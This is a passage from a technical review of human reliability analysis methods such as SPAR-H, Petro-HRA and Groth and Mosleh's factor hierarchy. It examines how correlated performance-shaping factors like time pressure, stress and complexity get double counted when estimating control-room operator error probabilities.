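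Among the Korean error events, the odds ratio for stress and time is (7 × 50) / (4 × 3), or about 29. A correlation among errors is compatible with three explanations, which have different consequences for SPAR-H. Stress and a shortage of time may really coincide in Korean control rooms, in which case multiplying is correct if each multiplier measures a separate effect. Crews may cope with either condition but fail disproportionately under both, in which case the product is too low. Or investigators may tend to mention stress when they report a shortage of time, and if they are describing one condition twice, the product is too high.

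Investigators can also create negative correlations. Someone who has already explained an error by a faulty procedure may not go on to look for a poor display. This could be why ergonomics and procedures correlate at −0.14 among the error events.

Such a file also can't supply multipliers, because it doesn't include the many occasions when hurried or stressed crews did the job properly. The 158 events without operator errors can't replace those occasions, because they are also unplanned shutdowns and safety-system starts, not a sample of ordinary work.

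Simulator experiments can record successes as well as failures, and Park and colleagues also analysed one. Six crews, each with three licensed operators, worked through six accident scenarios in a digital control room, for a total of 36 runs. Three crews held licences for the type of reactor simulated and three for other types. The experimenters set the operators' experience and the complexity of the scenarios. They used a rating scale to measure workload, which they treat as the counterpart of stress in SPAR-H. The correlation between workload and available time was only 0.053.

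The experiment is too weak a test to show that the link between stress and time in the event reports comes from studying only errors. To calculate the correlations, the researchers scored available time with SPAR-H's multipliers of 0.1 for sufficient time, 1 for nominal and 10 for insufficient. Eighteen runs scored 0.1, seventeen scored 1 and one scored 10. That one run accounts for about 90% of the variance in available time, so the 0.053 correlation depends largely on one crew's workload in that run. Time and complexity correlated at 0.394, but this mostly reflects the choice of scenarios. Two of the six scenarios had no time limit, and neither was in the most complex category.

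The same run also largely determines a result that appears to count against SPAR-H. Park and colleagues multiplied the SPAR-H values for experience, complexity and time, and found almost no correlation (0.085) between the product and the crews' actual error rates. The run with insufficient time has a product of 3 × 5 × 10 = 150, while no other run exceeds 15. A regression on scores for groups of correlated factors had a much higher correlation with the error rates (0.530), but it was fitted to those same error rates and used workload and situation awareness measured for the runs. The 0.530 is just the square root of the regression's reported goodness of fit, 0.281. How well either approach would predict a new crew's errors is still unknown.

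### Shrinking the multipliers

Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, used the Korean coefficient of 0.588 for stress and complexity to correct SPAR-H. They assume that a multiplier of 5 for high complexity reflects experience with tasks that were often also stressful, and that part of the increase is therefore due to stress.

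Let $x$ be the multiplier for complexity alone and $y$ the multiplier for the stress that typically comes with it. Together they must account for the whole increase, so $xy = 5$. To divide it between them, Takao and colleagues assume that the multipliers follow normal distributions with equal spread and correlation $\rho$. If both average 1, the nominal value, which reproduces their figures, the expected multiplier for stress is

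$$y = 1 + \rho(x - 1)$$

and substituting this into $xy = 5$ gives

$$\rho x^2 + (1-\rho)x - 5 = 0$$

With $\rho = 0.588$, the solution is $x = 2.59$, which leaves 1.93 for stress. By the same reasoning, the multiplier of 5 for extreme stress drops to 2.59. For a crew under extreme stress facing a highly complex diagnosis, the product of the two multipliers falls from 25 to 6.7 and the HEP from 0.25 to 0.067.

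The formula gives sensible results at both extremes. With no correlation, each multiplier stays at 5. With a perfect correlation, each becomes the square root of 5, so two ratings of the same influence multiply to 5 and count it only once.

The formula can also be tested on the control-room example, though Takao and colleagues did not do so. In that example, the one-at-a-time multipliers of 4.5 and 3.7 gave an HEP of 0.167 instead of the true 0.06. The two conditions correlate at 0.6, and applying the formula with that correlation reduces the multipliers to about 2.4 and 2.2, for an HEP of 0.053. The effect is split somewhat wrongly between time and stress, but the combined estimate is close to the true value.

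But if the analyst had started with the true multipliers of 3 and 2, the formula would have reduced those too, to 1.9 and 1.5, giving an HEP of 0.029, about half the true value. The correction assumes that SPAR-H's multipliers already contain the overlap. This is doubtful for stress, because the stress multipliers come only from THERP's values for step-by-step tasks, which already hold part of what SPAR-H calls complexity constant. The assumption may be more reasonable for the complexity multipliers, whose origin is less clear.

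The statistical assumptions are rough too. A normal distribution centred on 1 and wide enough to make 5 plausible would include many negative multipliers, which are meaningless. SPAR-H also allows complexity to improve performance, with a multiplier of 0.1 when the diagnosis is obvious. Takao and colleagues raise this to 0.19 because they attribute part of the improvement to low stress, which implies a stress multiplier of about 0.52. SPAR-H has no such value, because its best rating for stress is nominal. The 0.588 describes how often reports cited both stress and complexity as causes of the same error, not how the multipliers correlate.

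Anyone who accepts the method still has to choose a correlation. The table applies the formula to the figures from both countries. Its last column shows the product for a crew facing both extreme stress and high complexity.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Adjusted multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPAR-H as written) | 0 | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| Boring, diagnosis | 0.15 | 3.60 | 12.9 |
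| Boring, action | 0.35 | 2.96 | 8.8 |
| Park and colleagues, error events only | 0.52 | 2.67 | 7.1 |
| Park and colleagues, as published | 0.588 | 2.59 | 6.7 |

The 158 extra events make almost no difference to the product here, while using American diagnosis ratings instead of Korean reports nearly doubles it. The extra events would matter much more for procedures and experience, where a multiplier of 5 would shrink to 2.52 with the published coefficient of 0.646, but only to 3.76 with the coefficient of 0.12 found among error events.

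The formula also ignores the direction of influence: Takao and colleagues reduce both multipliers by the same rule, whichever condition produces the other.

### Effects that pass through another factor

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did take direction into account in *Performance Shaping Factor Dependency Assessment*. They analysed 872 aviation accidents using compilations of investigation reports from the Civil Aviation University of China. Logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome, identified five of their 14 factors as having a significant influence on crew error. The researchers then looked for mediation, in which one factor affects crew error through another.

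They found significant mediation in 16 combinations of factors but recommend that analysts account for only the eight with an indirect effect above 20%. In the control-room case, short time has a total effect of 4.5 and an effect of 3 with stress held fixed, so about 27% of the total effect passes through stress on the logarithmic scale. If the 20% threshold refers to shares of this kind, the control-room case would exceed it.

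This suits an analyst using multipliers better than a correlation does, because it separates out the part of an effect that another factor already accounts for. A threshold also keeps the work manageable, since 14 factors form 91 pairs. The causal order is the weak point, because investigators describe an accident after it is over, and a statistical model often fits their findings about as well with stress causing poor communication as with poor communication causing stress. The researchers have to choose the direction on other grounds.

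The sample also consists entirely of accidents, so the regression compares accidents involving crew error with accidents that usually had another cause, such as a mechanical failure or bad weather. If a factor such as weather is common in the second group, the regression will underestimate its effect on crew error, even if it makes ordinary flights much harder to handle.

### Recent Chinese event studies

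The problem of unmentioned factors recurs in recent work. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021, selected because operators had misperceived or misunderstood the situation. Five experts agreed on ratings for 11 factors, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The correlation between stress and complexity was 0.463, which is between the American figures and the published Korean one.

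If a report did not mention a factor, the experts entered 0. In a correlation, this ranks an unmentioned factor below a very poor one, so two factors can correlate only because reports tend to mention them together. The paper gives ratings for 11 example events. Five of them have a rating for stress, and all five also have a rating for complexity. Only one of the 11 has a rating for available time.

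Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.252 between stress and available time, and interpret it as evidence that tight time margins increase pressure on operators. But on their scales, a high score for time means ample time and a high score for stress means a calm operator, so a negative correlation implies that operators with more time were less calm. Either some ratings ran in the opposite direction from the published definitions, or the zeros produced the result. In either case, the correlation does not support the strong link between time and stress in the American and Korean data.

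*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether problems with screens and controls make operators more likely to depart from procedures. Of 59 Chinese events from 2021 to 2025, 46 involved a procedural problem, 22 involved an interface problem and 19 involved both. The abstract reports that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural deviation, based on an odds ratio of 2.35, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is this common. Procedural problems appeared in 86% of the events with an interface problem and 73% of those without, which makes them about 1.2 times as likely when there was an interface problem.

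The difference could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper. They propose treating the combination of interface and procedure as a separate performance-shaping factor, which would make sense if poor displays and poor procedures were worse together than their separate effects imply. But their data, like the Korean data, include only events in which something went wrong, so an association could equally arise because some plants have both problems. The Korean error events show the opposite pattern, though the difference is no more significant than the Chinese one. Investigators blamed procedures in 65% of the events with an ergonomic problem and 78% of those without.

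## How analysts rate overlapping factors

The correlations from the American incident reports are between ratings, which depend on the instructions as well as on the crew. Laumann and Rasmussen studied this in Norway, where consultants had applied SPAR-H in the petroleum industry. They interviewed some of the consultants, read finished analyses, and compared the SPAR-H guidelines with research on six of its eight factors.

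Their paper shows that the guidelines allow double counting, but it does not report how often the consultants had marked one circumstance under two factors or how much this changed the results.

### One hurried crew under two headings

Suppose the crew looking for the failed pump has as much time as the diagnosis normally takes, but believes time is running out and rushes. An analyst who follows the 2006 SPAR-H guideline records the hurry under available time. The only harmful level of that factor short of certain failure is "barely adequate time", which has a multiplier of 10. An analyst who follows the 2005 manual records the hurry under stress and might reasonably choose high stress, which has a multiplier of 2. A third analyst records it under both factors.

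| Where the analyst records the hurry | Multiplier | HEP for diagnosis | HEP for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Stress | 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Both | 20 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The first two analysts differ by a factor of five, but only the third has double counted. Inconsistency between analysts and double counting are therefore separate faults, and fixing the first does not necessarily fix the second. If a training course taught every analyst to mark both boxes, they would all agree on 0.20 and all be double counting.

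Later publications do not settle which factor should cover time pressure. *Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents* (Boring, Park and Ulrich, 2019) describes available time as "independent of any time pressure the personnel may experience", but shortly afterwards describes nominal time as adequate time "without undue time pressure". Boring was also lead author on the 2006 guideline.

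Laumann and Rasmussen found a similar problem with written procedures. SPAR-H rates the existence and quality of a procedure under "procedures", but the crew's use of it under "work processes". For an action task, a missing procedure multiplies the HEP by 50, while poor work processes multiply it by 5. Laumann and Rasmussen consider this illogical, since a crew that ignores its procedure is in much the same position as a crew that has none. A crew without a procedure also cannot use one, so an analyst could mark either factor or both. The HEP for the action is then 0.05 if the analyst marks only procedures, 0.005 if only work processes, and 0.25 if both, which is a fiftyfold range.

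The complexity rating can also reflect problems with procedures. The manual tells analysts to adjust it when a task requires operators to move repeatedly between procedures. Laumann and Rasmussen would record this under procedures, because the problem is how the procedures are written.

### Correlations that raters can create

Overlapping definitions could account for much of the correlation between time and stress in Boring's data, which was 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. An invented set of ratings for 1,000 subtasks, 200 of them short of time, illustrates how much. Causes unrelated to time put the crew under stress in 10% of subtasks, or 20 of the 200 that are short of time and 80 of the other 800. At this point, time and stress are uncorrelated.

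Now suppose the analysts also count time pressure as stress, as the manual allows, and therefore mark stress in half of the other 180 hurried subtasks. They have then marked stress in 110 of the 200 hurried subtasks and, as before, in 80 of the other 800. The correlation between the two factors rises from zero to 0.46. If they do so in three quarters of the 180, it reaches 0.64. These figures are close to Boring's, although in this invented case the whole correlation comes from counting time pressure under both factors.

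If analysts had used the stress factor as freely as its broad definition allows, it should correlate with most of the others. In Boring's diagnosis ratings, apart from time, stress correlates with none of the other six factors above 0.15. The link between stress and time is therefore specific to that pair. This fits a guideline that explicitly names time pressure as a form of stress, but it also fits the simpler explanation that running out of time is stressful.

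Asking a second analyst to rate the same events independently would not separate these explanations. If both analysts follow the manual, the first analyst's time ratings will still correlate with the second's stress ratings for the same reason. Researchers would need measurements that do not come from the rating form, such as the minutes available and the operators' heart rates. The Korean simulator experiment measured workload separately but included only one hurried run. The raters could therefore account for anywhere from very little to nearly all of Boring's correlation.

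### What Petro-HRA changed

Laumann and Rasmussen presented their redefinitions as work in progress towards a version of SPAR-H for the petroleum industry. The result was Petro-HRA, which Bye, Laumann and colleagues (2016) describe in *Petro-HRA, a New Method for Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry*. It has nine factors. It uses a single nominal HEP of 0.01 because its developers considered every control-room task a mixture of diagnosis and action.

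| Problem in SPAR-H | Proposal in 2014 | Petro-HRA |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure fits both time and stress | Put it under time, with multipliers of 50 and 10 | Adopted, with the same multipliers |
| Stress can include most other factors | Keep only "threat stress", the fear of harm | Adopted, with multipliers of 25, 5 and 2 |
| Work processes cover too much | Split into attitudes to safety and teamwork | Adopted, with management support added to attitudes |
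| Fitness for duty covers too much | Keep only fatigue | No separate factor |

In Petro-HRA, the rushed crew's hurry belongs under time. The analyst should mark threat stress only if the operators fear harm, which in the 2014 proposal included harm to their self-esteem or professional standing. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose between headings, but still has to choose a level. Operators who have to "speed up much" get a multiplier of 10, and those who have to "speed up very much" get 50. Two analysts could easily disagree about which level applies, and their HEPs would be 0.10 and 0.50, again a factor of five apart.

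Bye and colleagues hoped that clear definitions would reduce such differences. They also require analysts to compare the chosen level with the ones above and below it and write down specific reasons for choosing it. A reviewer can then at least see whether the same reason appears under two factors. According to *The Petro-HRA Project*, a page by Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), an update that began in 2020 drew on ten completed reports and interviews with users, and added clearer text and examples. This feedback is useful but does not measure agreement between analysts, which would require several of them to rate the same task.

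Some overlaps also remain in Petro-HRA, which gives strong management pressure for production as an example of very bad attitudes to safety. If operators rush because of that pressure, analysts could apply a multiplier of 50 for attitudes and another of 10 for time. This double counting would inflate the HEP more than it did in SPAR-H, where poor work processes multiply the HEP by at most 5.

Boring and colleagues applied both methods to the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which oil and gas escaped from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. They considered three tasks: detecting the inflow into the well, trying to stop it, and disconnecting the rig. The SPAR-H figures here leave out a later adjustment for dependence between the tasks.

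| Task | SPAR-H HEP | Petro-HRA product of multipliers | Petro-HRA HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the inflow | 0.11 | 100 | 1 |
| Try to stop it | 0.33 | 400 | 1 (calculated as 4) |
| Disconnect the rig | 0.55 | 25,000 | 1 (calculated as 250) |

Petro-HRA caps the HEP at 1, so its results no longer distinguish the three tasks. The first row, detection, is the most relevant to overlap. Boring and colleagues used the same evidence for both methods, and in SPAR-H they marked only one harmful factor for detection, a shortage of time. No single level in Petro-HRA has a multiplier of 100, so they must have marked at least two harmful factors in that method, even though its definitions are better separated.

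For the disconnection, the analysts rated stress higher than for the earlier tasks, and also marked the physical environment because fire made it hard to reach the control room. Both ratings are defensible because fire can frighten operators and also block their way, and these are separate effects of one cause. The high HEPs do not prove double counting, because the analysts were reviewing an accident that had already happened and expected values near 1.

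### Fourteen predictions for the same crews

To tell which method is more accurate, researchers need to compare predictions with counted crew failures, not just compare methods with each other. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) did this with 14 licensed crews at a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions without knowing how the crews had performed, and the people who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

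The four scenarios covered two kinds of accident, each in an easier and a harder version. In the first kind, a tube broke in a steam generator, where reactor heat boils water. In the second, the steam generators lost their water supply. The analysts estimated an HEP for each of the 15 possible human failures in these scenarios.

The predictions varied widely for both easy and difficult tasks. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the dispersion of calculated and experimental results at nearly a thousandfold. In the harder version of the broken-tube accident, seven of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator in time. One team of analysts had given this failure a human error probability (HEP) of 0.02. Another team gave an HEP of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed and 0.31 for one that no crew failed.

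The analysts also disagreed about which factors mattered and how much. The NRC study attributes this partly to analysts interpreting the factors differently, and warns that overlapping definitions can lead to double counting. The Halden researchers, who also had to rate factors, acknowledged that their definitions were not necessarily mutually exclusive. So when an analyst predicted a different factor from the one the researchers chose, the analyst may have misunderstood the crews or may only have used another label for the same thing.

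This could easily happen with one of the Halden ratings. In the harder loss-of-water scenario, faulty readings from two of the three steam generators hid the signal to start emergency cooling, and some crews started too late. The researchers blamed the misleading readings and not a shortage of time, because a crew that noticed the signal would still have had time to act. A SPAR-H analyst who focused on the late start might mark down available time as well as the instruments. The product of the multipliers would then be 500 instead of 50, although the crews were late only because of the instruments.

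The most systematic error in the study was that many methods gave HEPs that were too low for the hardest tasks. Double counting harmful factors can only raise an HEP, so omissions were evidently a bigger problem there than double counting. Some double counting may still have occurred, since an omission elsewhere in the same analysis could have hidden its effect.

For the easier tasks, the study could not have detected moderate double counting. Even if no crew fails in ten attempts, the study's upper bound for the HEP is 0.17. An analyst who raised a correct HEP from 0.05 to 0.10 by counting stress twice would still be within the bounds.

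### The same method in different hands

Each team at Halden used a different method, except for two that both used SPAR-H, so it was hard to distinguish the effect of the method from that of the analysts. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, therefore gave each of four methods to at least two teams. Nine teams predicted how four crews at an American plant would handle three simulated accidents. The predictions covered five possible failures, but the researchers collected crew data for only four. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors.

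The teams still disagreed substantially on every HEP, but by less than at Halden. The two SPAR-H teams agreed less with each other than did the two teams using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP. SPAR-H's eight adjustable factors may leave more room for interpretation, but two teams per method are too few to establish this.

Forester and colleagues found that teams using the same method could arrive at similar HEPs for very different reasons, or disagree about whether the risk lay mainly in the diagnosis or in the action. A plant that wanted to reduce the risk would then get different advice from each team. The causes they identify include which factor analysts chose for a particular effect and how strongly they rated it. They attribute these differences to both the method and the analyst, since unclear definitions leave analysts to choose and they choose differently.

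### Whether deeper analysis would remove the spread

Analysts may disagree mainly because some understand the accident better than others, and only secondarily because of the definitions. Both studies support much of this explanation. The team that gave an HEP of 0.02 where half the crews failed went wrong by assuming that diagnosis was over once the crew opened the emergency procedures, not by misreading a stress scale. Crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the procedures.

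SPAR-H allows the same decision. With every factor nominal, a task with both diagnosis and action has an HEP of 0.011, while the action alone has an HEP of 0.001. Leaving out the diagnosis therefore lowers the HEP elevenfold, a larger change than the fivefold difference between recording a crew's hurry as time and recording it as stress. The smaller spread in the American study also fits the idea that better information helps. But some of its analysts had taken part in the Halden study and most of the rest knew the Halden results, so the spread may be smaller because they learned from that study.

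Understanding the accident did not guarantee an accurate HEP, however. At Halden, methods that required analysts to describe in detail how a crew might fail gave richer and often accurate accounts of what went wrong, but their HEPs were not necessarily closer to the crews' results. Some other analysts correctly identified the conditions that troubled the crews but hardly changed the HEP. Plant visits also had drawbacks, because teams formed different impressions from interviews with the instructors.

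Differences in qualitative analysis therefore explain much of the spread, but some of it arises when analysts turn what they know into ratings, and this is where overlapping definitions cause problems. Neither study can show how large this part is, because every team worked out its own account of the accident before rating it. Researchers could measure it by giving several teams the same written account of a crew's situation and asking only for the ratings.

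## Fewer or better separated factors: Galyean's three and Groth and Mosleh's hierarchy

Petro-HRA separates overlapping factors by redefining them one at a time. Other researchers have revised the whole list, either by merging factors until few are left or by sorting them under common rules. SLIM includes an early attempt. In this method, judges rate each task on several factors, weight the factors by importance and add up the weighted ratings. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) gives an example in which the judges assign 100 points of importance to the quality of the information on the control panel, 50 to training, 30 to available time and 20 to procedures. Dividing by the total of 200 turns these into weights of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%.

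Because the weights always add up to 100%, a duplicated factor distorts the result differently than in SPAR-H. Suppose the judges add a scale for time pressure, also worth 30 points, that measures the same thing as available time. Time then has 60 of the 230 points, or 26%, and the weight of information falls to 43%. This overstates the risk of tasks with little time and understates the risk of tasks with plenty.

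The SLIM-MAUD program, which takes judges through the method on a computer, checks for related factors. Baweja and colleagues summarise the check as a rule for merging highly correlated scales, but Embrey and colleagues describe a more careful procedure. The program compares a judge's ratings of up to ten tasks. If two scales are statistically associated, the judge answers questions about whether the two factors contribute to success independently. The judge has to name a new factor to replace the pair only if their contributions are not independent. A judge can therefore keep two separate conditions that merely happen to occur together in those tasks.

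The questions are about interaction, because adding weighted ratings is valid only if the effect of one factor does not depend on the level of another. But the correlation that prompts them measures whether two factors vary together. Embrey and colleagues treat the statistical check as the stricter of the two, so the program skips the questions for any pair that passes it. Stress and inexperience could be uncorrelated across ten tasks and still be far worse together than their separate effects imply, and the program would not ask the judge about their interaction.

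### Galyean's three factors

Many later methods added factors. SPAR-H grew from six to eight during its development, and some people recommended a ninth. In 2006 William Galyean of Idaho National Laboratory argued that this was a mistake and that three factors could cover all of human performance: the individual, the organisation and the environment. Boring, who describes the proposal, thinks its main attraction, apart from saving work, is that three factors might be truly *orthogonal*. Orthogonal factors do not overlap, so an analyst using them could not count one effect twice.

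The idea is plausible because the three factors refer to different things: the person doing the task, the organization that employs them and the environment they work in. The analyst also has only three pairs of factors to keep separate, compared with 28 in SPAR-H. Limited time and a complex fault both belong to the environment, so the analyst gives them a single combined rating.

Stress is harder to place because, as Boring notes, the stress factor in SPAR-H covers both the operator's reaction, which belongs to the individual, and the pressures that cause it, which belong to the environment. An analyst could still record the same hurried crew under both headings. The three factors can also co-vary, for example in a badly run plant, however well Galyean defines them.

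A short list also leaves the analyst to combine the conditions within each heading. SPAR-H has multipliers of 10 for barely adequate time and 5 for high complexity, but an analyst with a single rating for the environment has to decide whether the two together should count as 10, 50 or something in between. The double-counting problem remains, and there is no longer a written formula to show how the analyst handled it.

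Boring accepts that a short list is safer for calculation but points out that HRA involves more than calculation. When analysts are looking for possible errors, a long list can help them notice some they would otherwise overlook. When they build the errors into a model of the plant, the length of the list hardly matters. When they estimate the HEP itself, a few factors are usually enough for a screening value, a rough estimate that helps them decide which errors need closer study. More factors can refine the estimate, but only if their multipliers come from data on human performance. Otherwise, in Boring's view, the detailed estimate is no more accurate than the rough one.

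The case for long lists is strongest in design. Engineers who learn that their planned control room worsens "the environment" still don't know what to change. Boring describes a technique that splits the ergonomics factor of SPAR-H into nine aspects of an interface, such as error messages, consistency and clearly marked exits. This helps designers, but splitting a factor can also inflate an HEP. Each of the nine aspects has the multipliers of the original factor, including 10 for "poor". An interface with poor error messages and poor consistency therefore gets a multiplier of 100, and one that is poor in all nine gets a billion, whereas SPAR-H would multiply the HEP by 10 for a poor interface. Boring presents the technique as a proof of concept and warns that nobody has validated the multipliers.

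Boring concludes that the number of factors should depend on the use, with more for analyses that need detail and fewer for calculations that need factors that do not overlap.

### Groth and Mosleh's hierarchy

A single list can serve both purposes if its items are nested, so that analysts can merge or divide them as needed. Groth, supervised by Ali Mosleh, developed such a list in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* (2009). Groth and Mosleh proposed it as a standard for the field in *A data-informed PIF hierarchy for model-based Human Reliability Analysis* (2012). They argue that existing methods share no standard set of factors, define them too loosely for consistent interpretation, and follow few rules about what can be a factor.

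Groth started from the Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA) database, in which the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory record events at nuclear plants. HERA has 11 broad factors, with more than 250 details that analysts can mark under them. The details came from several older methods and overlap. For example, inadequate supervision appears in slightly different words under both work processes and team dynamics. The two factors therefore correlate perfectly in events where supervision was poor, because analysts record the same fact under both.

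The structure came from IDAC, a model of control-room crews that Chang and Mosleh (2007) describe in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response*. Groth sorted the HERA details into this structure and revised it after three international workshops with HRA experts. About 40% of the details could have gone in more than one place, and Groth placed these case by case after reading the comments on each error.

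Groth also set out rules for any list of factors. The central rule is that definitions must not overlap, so that every observation belongs under exactly one factor. Groth distinguishes non-overlapping definitions from independence, because factors that are defined separately can still influence each other.

Another rule is that an analysis should cover one person's error at a time and include only what directly affected that person. Suppose a tired engineer writes a wrong step into a procedure and an operator follows it. The operator's record should include the bad procedure but not the engineer's fatigue. Without this rule, the record of each error would also include the causes of all the earlier ones. Analysts should also divide events into steps consistently, and factors should have neutral names, such as "procedure adequacy", so that they can describe good conditions as well as bad ones.

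Groth separates factors from the behaviour that indicates them. For example, ignoring a procedure may indicate that an operator has a poor attitude to safety, and the attitude is the factor. SPAR-H mixes factors and behaviour under "work processes".

The hierarchy has six groups at the top, according to which part of the system is responsible for a condition.

| Group | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
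| Organisation | Training programme, safety culture, staffing, procedures, tools |
| Team | Communication, coordination, direct supervision |
| Person | Knowledge, skills, attention, fatigue, attitude |
| Machine | Displays and controls, system responses |
| Situation | Task load, time load, task complexity, equipment faults |
| Stressors | Perceived severity, perceived urgency, responsibility for decisions |

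A dark room, for instance, is an organisational problem if nobody has changed the light bulbs, but a machine problem if the designers provided too few lights. Many of the factors divide further, as procedures do into availability and quality. An accident investigator can use this lowest level.

A researcher with little data has to merge factors instead. Groth suggests merging a factor with a related one if it was bad in fewer than 10% of the recorded errors, and splitting it if it was bad in more than 90%. The researcher then looks for implausible correlations, which in these data meant any above 0.95, and merges the factors responsible. If a factor analysis produces correlations greater than 1, which are impossible, the researcher merges more factors. Like the SLIM check, this procedure relies partly on statistics to decide which factors belong together, so a different data set could produce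 a different list.

### Nine factors and four error contexts

Groth applied the procedure to 158 human errors from 29 events, coding each factor as 1 if it was bad and 0 if it was adequate or unknown. Groth acknowledges that there are in theory only 29 independent data points.

Among the six top-level groups, ten of the 15 correlations were weaker than 0.3, and Groth concludes that the groups are largely separate. The highest correlation, 0.47, was between team and situation. These two would also fall under different headings in Galyean's list, so broad factors can still be correlated. Groth's figures are tetrachoric correlations, which estimate the correlation between continuous quantities assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no codes. Tetrachoric correlations tend to be larger than phi coefficients, which Park and colleagues calculated from the Korean reports, so the two sets of figures are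 not directly comparable.

The data were too sparse for a factor analysis of the full hierarchy, so Groth collapsed it to nine factors: training, organisational culture, resources, team, attitude, knowledge, machine, loads and perceptions, and complexity. The factor analysis then produced four groups, which Groth calls "error contexts". The loadings in the table measure how strongly each factor is associated with a context. A factor with a negative loading tended to be adequate when those with positive loadings were bad.

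| Error context | Factors, with loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loads and perceptions (0.72), training (0.67), team (0.54), complexity (0.41) |
| 2 | Organisational culture (0.75), attitude (0.74), knowledge (−0.37) |
| 3 | Organisational culture (−0.65), attitude (0.64), loads and perceptions (0.45), complexity (0.35) |
| 4 | Resources (0.98), complexity (0.34) |

Groth interprets the second context as errors by knowledgeable staff who have become careless in a lax organisation. Complexity appears in three of the four contexts, and Groth takes this as a sign that it contributes substantially to human error.

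The loadings only weakly support this. Complexity has the lowest loading in each of its three contexts, and Groth counts only loadings above 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.4, complexity would appear only in the first context. The fourth context is almost identical to resources, so complexity's place in it reflects little more than the 0.34 correlation between complexity and resources. The number of contexts is also uncertain. Groth's test of the four-context model gave a p-value of 0.015, and a low p-value in this test counts against the model. Groth accepts the model at the 1% level, but the test would reject it at the more usual 5% level.

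By Groth's definition, the factors in an error context raise the probability of error by more than they would if each acted alone. That is a claim about interaction, which records of errors alone cannot establish. To find out how dangerous a context is, a researcher also has to know how often it occurs when people make no error. Groth gives the formula, which is Bayes' theorem. With $E$ for an error and $C$ for the context,

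$$P(E \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(C \mid E)\,P(E) + P(C \mid \text{no } E)\,P(\text{no } E)}$$

Suppose a context is present in 30% of errors and the overall error probability is 0.01. If the context is also present in 30% of correctly performed tasks, the formula gives an error probability of 0.01 in that context, so the context makes no difference. If it is present in only 3% of correctly performed tasks, the result is about 0.09. Groth had no usable data on successes because event reports contain few details about them. She proposes relying on expert judgement until such data exist. Even with those data, the formula would give only the combined effect of the conditions, not their interaction.

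### Short time, stress and complexity in the hierarchy

The example of the crew with the failed pump helps test what better definitions can achieve. The table shows where the crew's three bad conditions fall in the full hierarchy, the nine-factor model and IDAC.

| Condition | Full hierarchy | Nine-factor model | IDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time | Time load (situation) | Loads and perceptions | Time-constraint load (strains and feelings) |
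| Stress | Perceived severity, urgency and responsibility (stressors) | Loads and perceptions | Stress (emotional arousal) |
| Complex fault | Task complexity (situation) | Complexity | Task-related load (strains and feelings) |

The hierarchy has no factor called stress. IDAC distinguishes four kinds of stress, but event reports rarely allow an analyst to tell them apart, so Groth replaced them with the perceptions that cause stress. An analyst who has recorded a shortage of time therefore cannot record it again under stress because it made the crew tense. Petro-HRA limits stress to the fear of harm, which has a similar effect.

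Time and stress are still not clearly separated. Groth says that perception distinguishes the stressors from the situation, but places time load in the situation group while defining it by the worker's perception that time is too short. Perceived urgency is the worker's sense of how quickly a bad outcome is approaching. In one event, a reactor operator conveyed a sense of urgency that put colleagues under pressure. Groth uses this as an example of time load for one error and of perceived urgency for another. Groth concedes that the role of perception limits how well the stressors can be separated from other factors. The correlation of 0.55 between time load and the perception factors could therefore be partly due to how they are defined.

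Complexity is better separated from time load. Groth defines it by features such as the number of steps, the precision and knowledge they require, and the ambiguity of the situation, none of which refers to a shortage of time. Yet time load and complexity correlate at 0.50. The conditions themselves probably co-vary or interact, rather than overlap in definition, and rewriting the definitions would not change that.

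The nine-factor model puts time and stress under one factor, loads and perceptions, so analysts do not count them twice. In Boring's comparison of lists, this factor corresponds to both available time and stress in SPAR-H. However, the model cannot distinguish a frightened crew with plenty of time from a calm crew with too little. Complexity remains a separate factor and correlates with loads and perceptions at 0.46, so multipliers estimated for one factor at a time could still exaggerate their combined effect, as they did for short time and stress in the control-room example.

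IDAC has 50 factors in 11 groups, because Chang and Mosleh designed it for computer simulation and a program needs an explicit rule for every influence. They treat factors within a group as independent and allow dependencies only between groups. Time-constraint load and task-related load, which includes complexity, are both in the strains and feelings group, which influences a separate group containing stress. Short time and complexity can therefore both cause stress but are independent of each other.

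Chang and Mosleh took care to separate task-related load from time-constraint load. They define task-related load per unit of time, so a longer task does not automatically have a higher load. Time-constraint load compares the time operators think they have with the time they think they need, and a harder diagnosis usually needs more time. For example, a crew may have 20 minutes and expect to need 10. If confusing alarms double the expected time to 20 minutes, the crew has no margin left, and its task-related load has also risen. The alarms have worsened both factors, although no observation fits both definitions. Chang and Mosleh describe precise, non-overlapping definitions as extremely difficult to achieve.

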